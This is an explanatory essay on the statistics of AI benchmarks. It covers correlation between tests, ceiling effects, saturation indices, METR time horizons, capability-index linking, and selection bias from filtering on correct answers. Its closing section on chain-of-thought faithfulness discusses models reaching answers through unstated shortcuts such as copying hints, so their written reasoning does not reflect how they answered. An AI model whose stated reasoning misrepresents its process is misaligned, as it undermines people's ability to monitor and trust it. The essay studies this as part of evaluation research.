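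But Krakauer's own figures make it quite possible. On a scale of general ability from 0 to 100, based on these four benchmarks and one more, Llama 2 70B Chat (July 2023) scores 0 and GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 58. Both are in the earlier group, so that group spans at least 58 points. The last group includes the two models Krakauer places at 100, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. It would be enough for the other two models in that group to be within about 10 points of them.

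The number of models is a worse problem. A single correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. Averaging six pairs helps less than averaging six independent correlations would, because all six come from the same four models. The 64% is no more informative, because four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component's share would average 60 to 65% even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for the usual check against random data, and calls the second factor in this period only suggestive.

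Krakauer puts more weight on the drop between the second and third periods. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science added, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that general progress over time cannot explain this, since there is almost no trend within six months. But only the third period lasted six months; the second lasted thirteen. On the four-benchmark figures, range restriction would lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 if the spread in the third period were 0.52 times that in the second, which could well be the case for a period about half as long.

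Krakauer's strongest result is that the general factor is more than a by-product of time. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to score well for their date on the others. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71.

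Sha and Zhao studied far more models. They sorted the 4,576 on the Open LLM Leaderboard by overall score and calculated effective dimensionality for 500 models at a time. This measure would be 1 if the leaderboard's six tests all ranked the models identically and 6 if the tests were unrelated and their scores varied equally. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. The difference between the upper middle and the top is much too large to be due to chance, and Sha and Zhao think it reflects different approaches to training.

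To check that changes in spread were not driving the results, they rescaled every test to the same standard deviation within each group. This doesn't remove range restriction. In a narrow group, the scatter is large compared with the differences in ability, and multiplying all of a test's scores by the same number doesn't change that ratio. They would need to show how much general ability varied within each group. Each group also consists of models with similar total scores, and selecting models this way can lower the correlations between tests through Berkson's paradox.

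### Telling specialisation from a narrow sample

The derivation suggests that, rather than comparing correlations, it is better to fit a line to older models' scores that predicts one benchmark from another, then measure how far recent models fall from it. If the sample is merely narrow, the slope and the scatter will be the same as before. If developers have specialised, recent models will lie farther from the line. If one benchmark is nearly solved, its scores bunch together, so the line flattens and the scatter usually shrinks. Krakauer puts the start of saturation at about 90%, and estimates that the best MMLU scores are levelling off at around 94%. The method therefore needs two benchmarks on which even the best models score well below the ceiling.

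Larger scatter could still come from noise. Repeating the tests with new questions would help to rule that out, because only a real strength should persist. A real strength in coding should also show up on other coding tests. More questions and more tests make both checks easier. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables of data, includes a proof that disagreement between two benchmarks falls exponentially as their designers add datasets, at a rate that in the long run depends only on the two models closest together. A few datasets are enough to rank models that are far apart, and nearly all the rest are needed to separate models that are close.

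*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same kind of gain on a November 2026 leaderboard. The task was to predict which of two recent models, ranked within three places of each other, would do better on a benchmark left out of the calculation. The predictions improved as they drew on more of the other benchmarks.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared the answers of models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Any two of them gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions, even when their overall scores were similar. Models with the same score are therefore not interchangeable, but the differences would show specialisation only if they followed subjects or skills, and did so again on new questions.

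The closest thing to such a study so far is *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests don't, using data from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests under the same conditions. In July 2026 the leaderboard had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic: one of professional tasks, one of command-line work, and two in which a model uses tools for tasks such as banking procedures. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds for success before analysing the scores. The mean rank correlation among the twelve benchmarks was 0.79.

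The structural test used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but counts only the variation that benchmarks share. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Zhu then subtracted the effect of release date from every score and looked for a separate economic factor, accepting a factor only if it was larger than random data would normally produce. Only one factor met this threshold, so by this test the economic benchmarks measure nothing distinct.

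In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their simple average or three factors that could account for different strengths. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.5). The average therefore left out some information that helps predict scores, so the two tests led to opposite conclusions.

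Zhu attributes the disagreement to how strict each test is. With 96 configurations, a second factor had to reach a size of 1.57 to stand out from chance, and in the original scores it reached only 0.91. A small but consistent improvement in prediction is much easier to detect. The results are consistent with one large general ability and modest differences in strengths that are too small to count as factors in a sample of this size. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the differences are not specifically economic.

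The predictive result depends on the method. It held for both linear methods Zhu tried, but with decision-tree methods the simple average did better. The tree methods were less accurate overall, which is a reason to prefer the linear result, though not a decisive one. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, and notes that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

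Subtracting the effect of release date also makes a wide sample behave more like a narrow one, because it leaves only the differences that date doesn't predict. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set. The confidence interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so these data can't establish how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from time. Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same release window.

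### Why the top scorer is often not the best

The scatter that weakens correlations among the best models also makes it hard to pick the very best one. Suppose a test correlates at 0.73 with some outcome, such as the quality of a model's real work. A model 2 standard deviations above average on the test is expected to be 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 standard deviations above average on the outcome. Individual models will vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of 0.68 in the same units.

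*Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 essay, observes that very tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest players are not the best. Similarly, the players with the fastest serves are not the best at tennis. The essay argues that these patterns can arise without any hidden drawback, such as clumsiness in very tall people. On a scatter plot, two correlated qualities form an ellipse, which has no sharp point in its top right corner, so the person farthest to the right is usually a little below the person at the top.

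The essay also gives an explanation in terms of numbers of people. Imagine that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. For every 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are around 500 who are 3 above. Probably none of the 10 is also 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about 11 of the 500 will be. Those 11 have a total of 5, and a typical member of the brilliant 10 has a total of 4. The richest people are therefore likely to come from the larger group, although the brilliant 10 are richer on average. (One of the essay's figures needs correcting. It expects someone 4 standard deviations up on one quality to be 2 up on another when R² is 0.5. That is right for a correlation of 0.5, but an R² of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, which gives 2.8.)

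The same thing happens with AI models, since one model tops a benchmark and several others usually score just below it. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. It ranked 12 models on the benchmark and again on changes that real companies had made. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, far higher than most tests achieve, and the same five models led both. But Claude Sonnet, second on the benchmark, was only fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place had almost the same score. Excluding two changes at American banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

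Averaging several tests does not avoid the problem. The model with the best average on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 441st out of 4,576 models in mathematics. When Sha and Zhao gave the six tests random weights, a different model came first 38% of the time.

The top scorer is still the model most likely to be the best. Suppose one model is 2 standard deviations above average on a test, ten others are 1.5 above, and test scores have a correlation of 0.73 with performance in practice. The leader has about a 19% chance of performing best in practice, while each of the others has about 8%. A buyer who can try only one model should therefore try the leader, but one of the other ten will be better about four times out of five, so it makes sense to try several on the actual work when possible.

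## What a score near the top of the scale can show

Two good models are hardest to tell apart when both get nearly everything right. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, lets evaluators calculate how much harder it gets. In the simplest version, often called the Rasch model, the chance of solving a question depends only on the gap between the solver's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

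P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

When a solver's ability equals a question's difficulty, the solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Ability has no maximum on this scale, so a solver can be far better than any question in the test requires.

Suppose a test has 200 independent questions, all with a difficulty of 0. An AI model that gets half of them right has an ability of 0, and one that gets 63% right has an ability of 0.53. A score of 95% corresponds to an ability of 2.94 and a score of 97% to 3.48. This gap is also 0.53, so two percentage points near the top of the scale represent the same difference in ability as thirteen in the middle.

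But those two points are much easier to get by luck. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(P(1 − P)/*n*) for a test of *n* questions. That is about 3.5 points for the model at 50% and 3.4 for the one at 63%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.9 points, so a 13-point lead is 2.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Near the top, the standard error of the difference shrinks to 2.0 points, but the lead shrinks even more, to 2 points, which is only 1.0 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in almost a third of comparisons.

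Adding questions would help, but the test would need about 1,340 in total to separate 95% from 97% as clearly as 200 questions separate 50% from 63%. The designer could get the same separation with the original 200 questions by raising their difficulty from 0 to 2.94, which would lower the two models' expected scores to 50% and 63%.

### How precisely a test measures ability

Psychologists call a test's precision at a given level of ability its test information. In the Rasch model it is the sum, over all the questions, of the chance of getting each one right times the chance of getting it wrong:

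I(θ) = Σ P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√I, where I is the information the test provides about ability. A question adds the most information when the solver has an even chance of answering it correctly, and almost none when success is nearly certain.

| Expected score on the 200 questions | Test information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.14 |
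| 80% | 32 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 0.71 |

A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. If a model gets all 200 right, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 98.5%, which means an ability above 4.2. That helps a lot in judging whether a model can do this kind of task, but hardly at all in judging which of two such models is better.

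Real questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong solvers from weak ones. A slope, *a*, multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, and each question's information is multiplied by *a*². Whole benchmarks differ in the same way, and Epoch AI draws a curve for each one that relates its scores to the ECI. A benchmark with a steeper curve measures more precisely but over a narrower range, so it saturates more quickly.

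*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the ECI to rate a hypothetical model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The model's estimated ECI is 161.6, give or take 0.75. For a score of 95%, the estimate is 176, give or take 4. The error grows more than fivefold because the calculation assumes the same amount of noise in every score. Sampling error shrinks near the ceiling, and if it were the only noise, the error in the ability estimate would grow by a factor of about 2.3. According to the post, constant noise is a poor assumption near the ends of the curve, so the true increase is probably between these two figures.

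### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 200 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and the two strong models score about 90% and 92% instead of 95% and 97%.

The evaluator can still compare the two models nearly as well as before, because both lose the same ten questions. But an evaluator who assumed the key was sound and converted the scores into ability would calculate a gap of 0.24, less than half the true gap of 0.53. The same ten errors would hardly affect the weaker pair, whose apparent gap would fall only from 0.53 to 0.50. A 5% error rate that did little harm when the benchmark was new can therefore become a serious problem as models improve. The errors also make the best models look as if they still have something to learn, when their answers may be right and the key wrong.

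If the answer key contains mistakes, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. A score clearly above that level is a warning sign that the model may have seen the key in training, since that is the easiest way to reproduce the key's mistakes.

Automatic tests of computer code can have the same fault. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions (cited in Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks it studied, under a broad definition that included leaked questions and unbalanced data as well as wrong answers.

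### How many benchmarks are saturated

Those 60 benchmarks were all text-only, and most came from developers' reports or widely cited papers. For each one, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best scores on a public leaderboard and divided the gap between first and fifth place by its standard error. They then turned the result, R, into an index:

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five are tied, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows larger than chance would explain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper calls high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

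The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and to keep size alone from making them look unsaturated, the paper used the square root of the number of questions. This treats a test of 200 questions as if it had about 14. If the first and fifth models scored 97% and 95% on such a test, the index would be 0.93, or very high. With all 200 questions counted, it would be 0.35. Under the square-root method, scores of 63% and 50% would get an index of 0.61, which the paper classes as moderate saturation, even though a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

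The paper tested this choice. When it used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same category. So the index is a good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but not to how many have stopped being useful.

The index also doesn't depend much on how high the scores are. The formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models clustered at 30% can look as saturated as five at 97%. The paper calls the first situation stagnation and describes it as often hard to distinguish from saturation. The difference is important to evaluators because a stagnant benchmark has plenty of room left for higher scores, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again, as reasoning models did on some tests.

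The study also looked for design features that keep a benchmark useful for longer. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, and the paper gives ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had lasted well. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last better than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice ones, and those with questions generated from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.

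Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference either. The paper concludes that secrecy alone won't prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The effect of age is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

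The paper reports, as one of its main findings, that larger tests had lower saturation. Part of this follows from the formula, which includes the number of questions. With the paper's square root, a test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error, so its saturation index is lower even if every score stays the same. Using more questions is still good advice, but the arithmetic of standard errors supports it better than the survey does.

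If a saturated benchmark covers a skill well and has an accurate answer key, five models tied at 99% have probably mastered that skill, and the reasonable response is to test something else.

### Where METR's tasks run out

The length of METR's longest tasks limits the time horizons it can measure. None of its 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and Cotra counts only 19 that take more than eight. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

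If a model solves 75% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon, the task length at which success falls to 50%, lies somewhere beyond 16 hours. METR has few tasks that long and none past 30 hours, so the estimate has to come from the steepness of the success curve, β, which depends mostly on shorter tasks. The curve's formula gives a horizon of 100 hours if β is 0.6 and 54 hours if β is 0.9, and the data on long tasks could not show which is right.

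In March 2026 Alexander Barry published a note for METR on how much such choices matter. METR had just found that its software mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and raised the estimated horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon on the chart, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than its actual ones.

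The reason is that strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which the S-shaped curve makes very unlikely. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and even one failure that is nearly impossible under a curve counts heavily against it. A few failures on trivial tasks are therefore enough to flatten the whole curve. The figures in the note imply a β of about 0.6 for the real data, which gives Opus 4.6 a 2% chance of failing a one-minute task. Without the easy failures, β rises to a little over 0.9, and that chance drops to about 0.3%.

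Both curves still have to fit the results on tasks of a few hours. They cross a little beyond five hours, at a success rate of roughly 60%. The steeper curve is higher on shorter tasks, so the 80% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five) almost doubles to more than two hours. It is lower on longer tasks, so it reaches 50% sooner. The fall in the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 comes from what the model did on tasks of a few minutes, so it isn't evidence of how Opus 4.6 handles a ten-hour task. Barry found a large effect only for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the end of the list.

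Barry also tried about ten other curves. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on any task, however easy, and some made no assumption about the shape. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. The familiar curve with the same β for every AI model best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the calculation, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

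### Noise in the task lengths

Task lengths are also uncertain. Barry found that about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include several whose lengths were overestimated, just as the top scorer on a test has usually had some luck. Solving one of these overestimated tasks makes a model look better than it is.

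A simple precaution against overestimated task lengths is to record every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours. This lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so the long horizons can't be due to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

A more ambitious correction is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but anyone can add more. Barry did so 200 times at each of several levels, recalculated the horizon each time and fitted a curve to the results:

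horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(*kλ*)

Here *λ* is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and *k* is how fast the horizon grows with *λ*. Setting *λ* to −1 estimates the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise (*λ* = 1) raised the horizon by about 57% on the fitted curve, so the noise-free estimate is 12 hours divided by 1.57, or 7 hours 38 minutes.

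The extrapolation is risky because it estimates the horizon at a lower noise level than the real data, while every simulation has more noise than the real data. The simulations also gave widely varying results, with the same amount of noise added again sometimes leaving the horizon unchanged and sometimes raising it by 150%. Barry could not rule out a true correction of anything from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

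| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 h 30 min |
| Success credited on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Same β for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min |

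The private tasks are those whose instructions and solutions METR has not published. The other 34 of the 228 are public, so they could have been in a model's training data. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that involve making a program run better. Barry considers the scores genuine and thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

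Every row of the table is inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just. The table therefore supports the interval more than it supports the central estimate of 12 hours. Most of these corrections lower the estimate, but 12 hours was not necessarily too high. ErnestScribbler's allowance for people who failed the tasks raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and points to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects were unusually well specified, but a task list that ends at 30 hours can't include evidence of this kind.

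The same problem has appeared with much shorter tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve fit less well. The post estimates a time horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. Even the low end of that wide range is above the 7 minutes that the same researchers had earlier expected models to pass in 2028, so a nearly saturated test could still show that their forecast was too slow.

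### What a better curve can recover

The October 2026 re-analysis by Nguyen and Fithian shows what can be learned from the same data with better statistics. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend to fit the results as long as longer tasks never became easier on average. With this curve, they found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

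A fuller version adds item response theory (IRT). It gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below what the task's length would suggest, and lets related tasks be harder or easier as a group. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at one task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, METR's curves would predict that an AI model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks, and METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by running the ones it has more often.

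Both versions predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian calculated. The gains came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The more flexible curve helps where there are many tasks and the old assumption was wrong. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, because the few tasks at the top of the scale provide no extra information for fitting a more flexible curve.

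They also compared METR's horizons with the abilities that their IRT calculation assigned to the same models. After a simple rescaling, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched the new horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability better than it tracks time. Its steady rise can be real even if "4 minutes" or "15 minutes" is the wrong label for a particular point.

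### Longer tasks

In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR accepted that it needed much longer tasks, since most of the original ones took people 8 hours or less. The update by Kinniment and colleagues followed on 20 November. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

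This is the right remedy, for the same reason that 200 harder questions were more useful than a thousand extra easy ones. On the old list, a horizon of about 40 hours would have been pure extrapolation. Whatever its exact value, the new result also shows that the old ceiling hid real progress.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months needs more care because it depends on the estimates for earlier models. At that pace, going from 12 hours to 40 takes a little over six months. If Opus 4.6 was really at the SIMEX figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, reaching 40 hours at the same pace takes between eight and nine months. The best way to keep errors at the end of the old task list out of the trend is to test the older models on the new tasks as well.

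It is also unclear whether the time humans take tracks difficulty in the same way on the longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty could be unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours. If each doubling of length added only half as much difficulty there as it did before, models that improved at a constant rate would double their horizons twice as fast. METR can check for this by estimating the difficulty of each new task from the results, as the re-analysis did for the old ones.

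### Joining one benchmark to the next

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The ECI, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks, avoids this problem by linking them through models tested on more than one.

Three imaginary models illustrate this. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a newer one scores 88%, which makes the newer one 2 units more able on the Rasch scale. The newer model scores 12% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above its ability. The latest model scores 50% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units above the newer model and 4 above the old one. The old and latest models are now on one scale, although they have never taken the same test. The latest would be expected to score 98% on the easy test, where its lead would be hard to see, and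 the old one would be expected to score about 2% on the hard test.

Linking therefore extends the scale at both ends, because each test only has to measure the models in its own range. It can't restore information that a saturated test has lost, so the ECI still needs a benchmark that is difficult for the best current models. Without one, its top end will be as imprecise as METR's was.

The method assumes that the two tests measure the same ability. If the model in the middle had special training for the hard test, worth half a unit, its score would make that test look half a unit easier than it is, and every model scored only on the hard test would be rated half a unit too low. Using ten linking models with unrelated strengths and weaknesses of that size would reduce the typical error to about 0.16 units. But if developers had trained all ten for the hard test, the errors would all be in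 the same direction, and adding more such models would not remove them.

Epoch AI justifies the single scale by the high correlations between benchmarks, but these are weaker evidence for models released close together. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds the objection that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty can suit both. Its model therefore gives each test taker four abilities instead of one. This can describe specialists better, but it also needs enough shared results to link the tests on four scales.

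### More tests for the strongest models

A ceiling makes each test less informative about the best models, but evaluators can compensate by giving those models more tests, and to some extent they already do. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it prioritizes frontier models and has patchier results for smaller ones. A frontier model may therefore have a more precise overall score than a weaker model that few people have tested. A model scoring 95% on the 200 questions above would need a little over five such tests to be measured as precisely as one test measures a model scoring 50%.

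The precision of capability scores can vary widely between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen, using capability scores derived from 4,605 results for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The median standard error of these scores is 0.135 units, but the errors range from 0.033 for the best-measured model to 3.337 for the worst-measured, about a hundred times as large.

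Some of that difference comes from how many tests each model took, and the paper's formula makes the number of tests especially important:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a*(θ − *d*) + error

*s* is a model's score on a benchmark, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.449 for every benchmark and at every score. If *a* is 1 and the benchmarks' difficulties are known exactly, one result gives a standard error of 0.449, and eleven results give 0.135, the same as the paper's median.

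This formula treats a score of 99% as being as informative about ability as a score of 50%, but on a real test it is less informative. With 200 questions, sampling error alone is 0.14 on this scale at 50%, 0.41 at 97% and 0.71 at 99%. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty for models close to the ceiling on short tests. More tests do help at the frontier, but a small standard error from this type of calculation does not prove that the ceiling has done no harm.

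Zhu also checked the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and was able to test nine of the ten. In six of those nine, models with the same estimated ability got different scores depending on when they came out. This could happen if the questions had leaked into later models' training data. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998).

The distances between them changed much more. When the capability scores were treated as exact, the estimated yearly fall in price at constant capability shrank from 59% to 32%. The method chosen in advance gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, which could be due to chance. A buyer who only wants the best model can ignore this problem, but anyone who uses the scale to measure how much better the newest models are, or how fast they are improving, needs to know which benchmarks the scale depends on.

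## Samples filtered by success or failure

Evaluators often exclude failed attempts, for example by timing only the people who finished a task or examining only the answers a model got right. Statisticians call this conditioning on success. It changes the average of any quantity that is correlated with success, and a short formula gives the size of the change.

Let C be 1 for an attempt that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, and let A be the quantity the evaluator wants to average. The product AC equals A for successes and 0 for failures, so the average of A among successes is the average of AC divided by the success rate, P(C = 1). Subtracting the average of A among all attempts gives

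average of A among successes − average of A among all = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance Cov(A, C) is the average of AC minus the product of the averages of A and C. It is positive if A tends to be higher in successful attempts. The formula is plain algebra, so it holds no matter why A and C are related.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and explains each answer. On easy tasks, it is right 90% of the time and its explanation is accurate 80% of the time. On hard tasks, the figures are 50% and 40%. Within each kind of task, being right and explaining accurately are independent. Over all 200 attempts, 60% of the explanations are accurate. Among the 140 right answers, 92 explanations are accurate (72 on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones), or 65.7%. The formula gives the same difference, since the covariance is 0.46 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.04, and dividing by 0.70 gives 5.7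 points.

Right answers look better explained here only because 64% of them come from easy tasks. The 65.7% figure is fine for someone who will only see right answers, but it is too high as a description of the model's explanations in general.

### Reasoning that matches the answer

Many AI models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps helps people monitor a model only if the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One way to test faithfulness is to change a step and see whether the answer changes as it should.

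Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what happens to a faithfulness test when evaluators count only the problems a model originally got right. They generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Each model solved the original problem and then, as a separate task, a version with one intermediate value changed. The model complied if it gave the correct answer to the edited version. A program could compute that answer for any problem, so Pan and Pan could score compliance even when the model had got the original wrong. Most tests in ordinary language have no answer key for the edited versions.

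Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original problems. It complied on 507 of the 1,000 edited versions (50.7%), and on 299 of the 515 whose originals it had solved (58.1%). Counting only the problems it had originally solved therefore raised its compliance rate by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). The same filter raised the rates of three other models by 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, though the two smallest increases could easily be chance.

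A filter like this can also distort comparisons, because it removes more of a weak model's attempts than a strong one's. DeepSeek-v4-pro got 66.5% of the originals right and had the highest compliance of the four models, at 55.5%. Among correct answers its compliance was 57.9%, slightly below GLM-5.3's, so the filter alone removed a lead of almost five points. Neither difference is reliable, because DeepSeek-v4-pro attempted only 200 problems.

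Difficulty is the obvious possible explanation. If harder problems lower both accuracy and compliance, the filter keeps a larger share of the easy ones, as in the invented example. Pan and Pan used the number of steps they could edit as a rough measure of difficulty.

| Editable steps | Problems | Original right | Complied, all | Complied, original right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92% | 94% |
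| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 38% | 41% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 43% | 50% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32% | 40% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55% | 61% |

A covariance is the sum of a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. For GLM-5.3, differences between the rows of this table account for 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points, with an interval from 27% to 69%. The rest remains among problems with the same number of steps.

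The 42.8% is not the share that difficulty causes, because the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 complied more often on the 11-step problems than on those with 3 to 8 steps. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%. Difficulty that neither measure captures probably accounts for some of the remainder. The edited problem is a separate task with most of the same arithmetic, so a model that finds one version hard will tend to find the other hard too. For the same reason, some failures counted as unfaithful reasoning may be ordinary arithmetic errors.

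A different mechanism could produce a gap even if every problem were equally hard. A model can reach the right answer by following its written steps, or by a shortcut such as copying a hint. Suppose it follows its steps in half of its attempts and is always right when it does, while a shortcut gives the right answer in 40% of the other attempts. The model then gets 70% of its answers right, and it followed its written steps in 71% of those correct attempts, compared with 50% of all attempts. Success is a collider, a result with two separate causes, and selecting on it creates a statistical link between them.

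In their main runs, Pan and Pan checked whether models took a shortcut by copying an answer stated in the problem, and their detector found no copying. But it could not catch a model that silently copied a correct answer, and 72% of the stated answers were correct in the run they checked. The simple version of the shortcut theory also predicts gaps of 12 to 56 points for these four models, many times larger than the observed gaps. The study therefore offers some support for difficulty as the explanation and none for shortcuts, though it can't rule shortcuts out.

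A separate probe shows how filtering for correct answers could hide copying if it occurred. Pan and Pan told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong, and it gave that value in all 12 cases, including one where it had first worked out the right answer. A filter that kept only correct answers would have removed all 12, the study's clearest cases of a model whose answer did not come from its reasoning.

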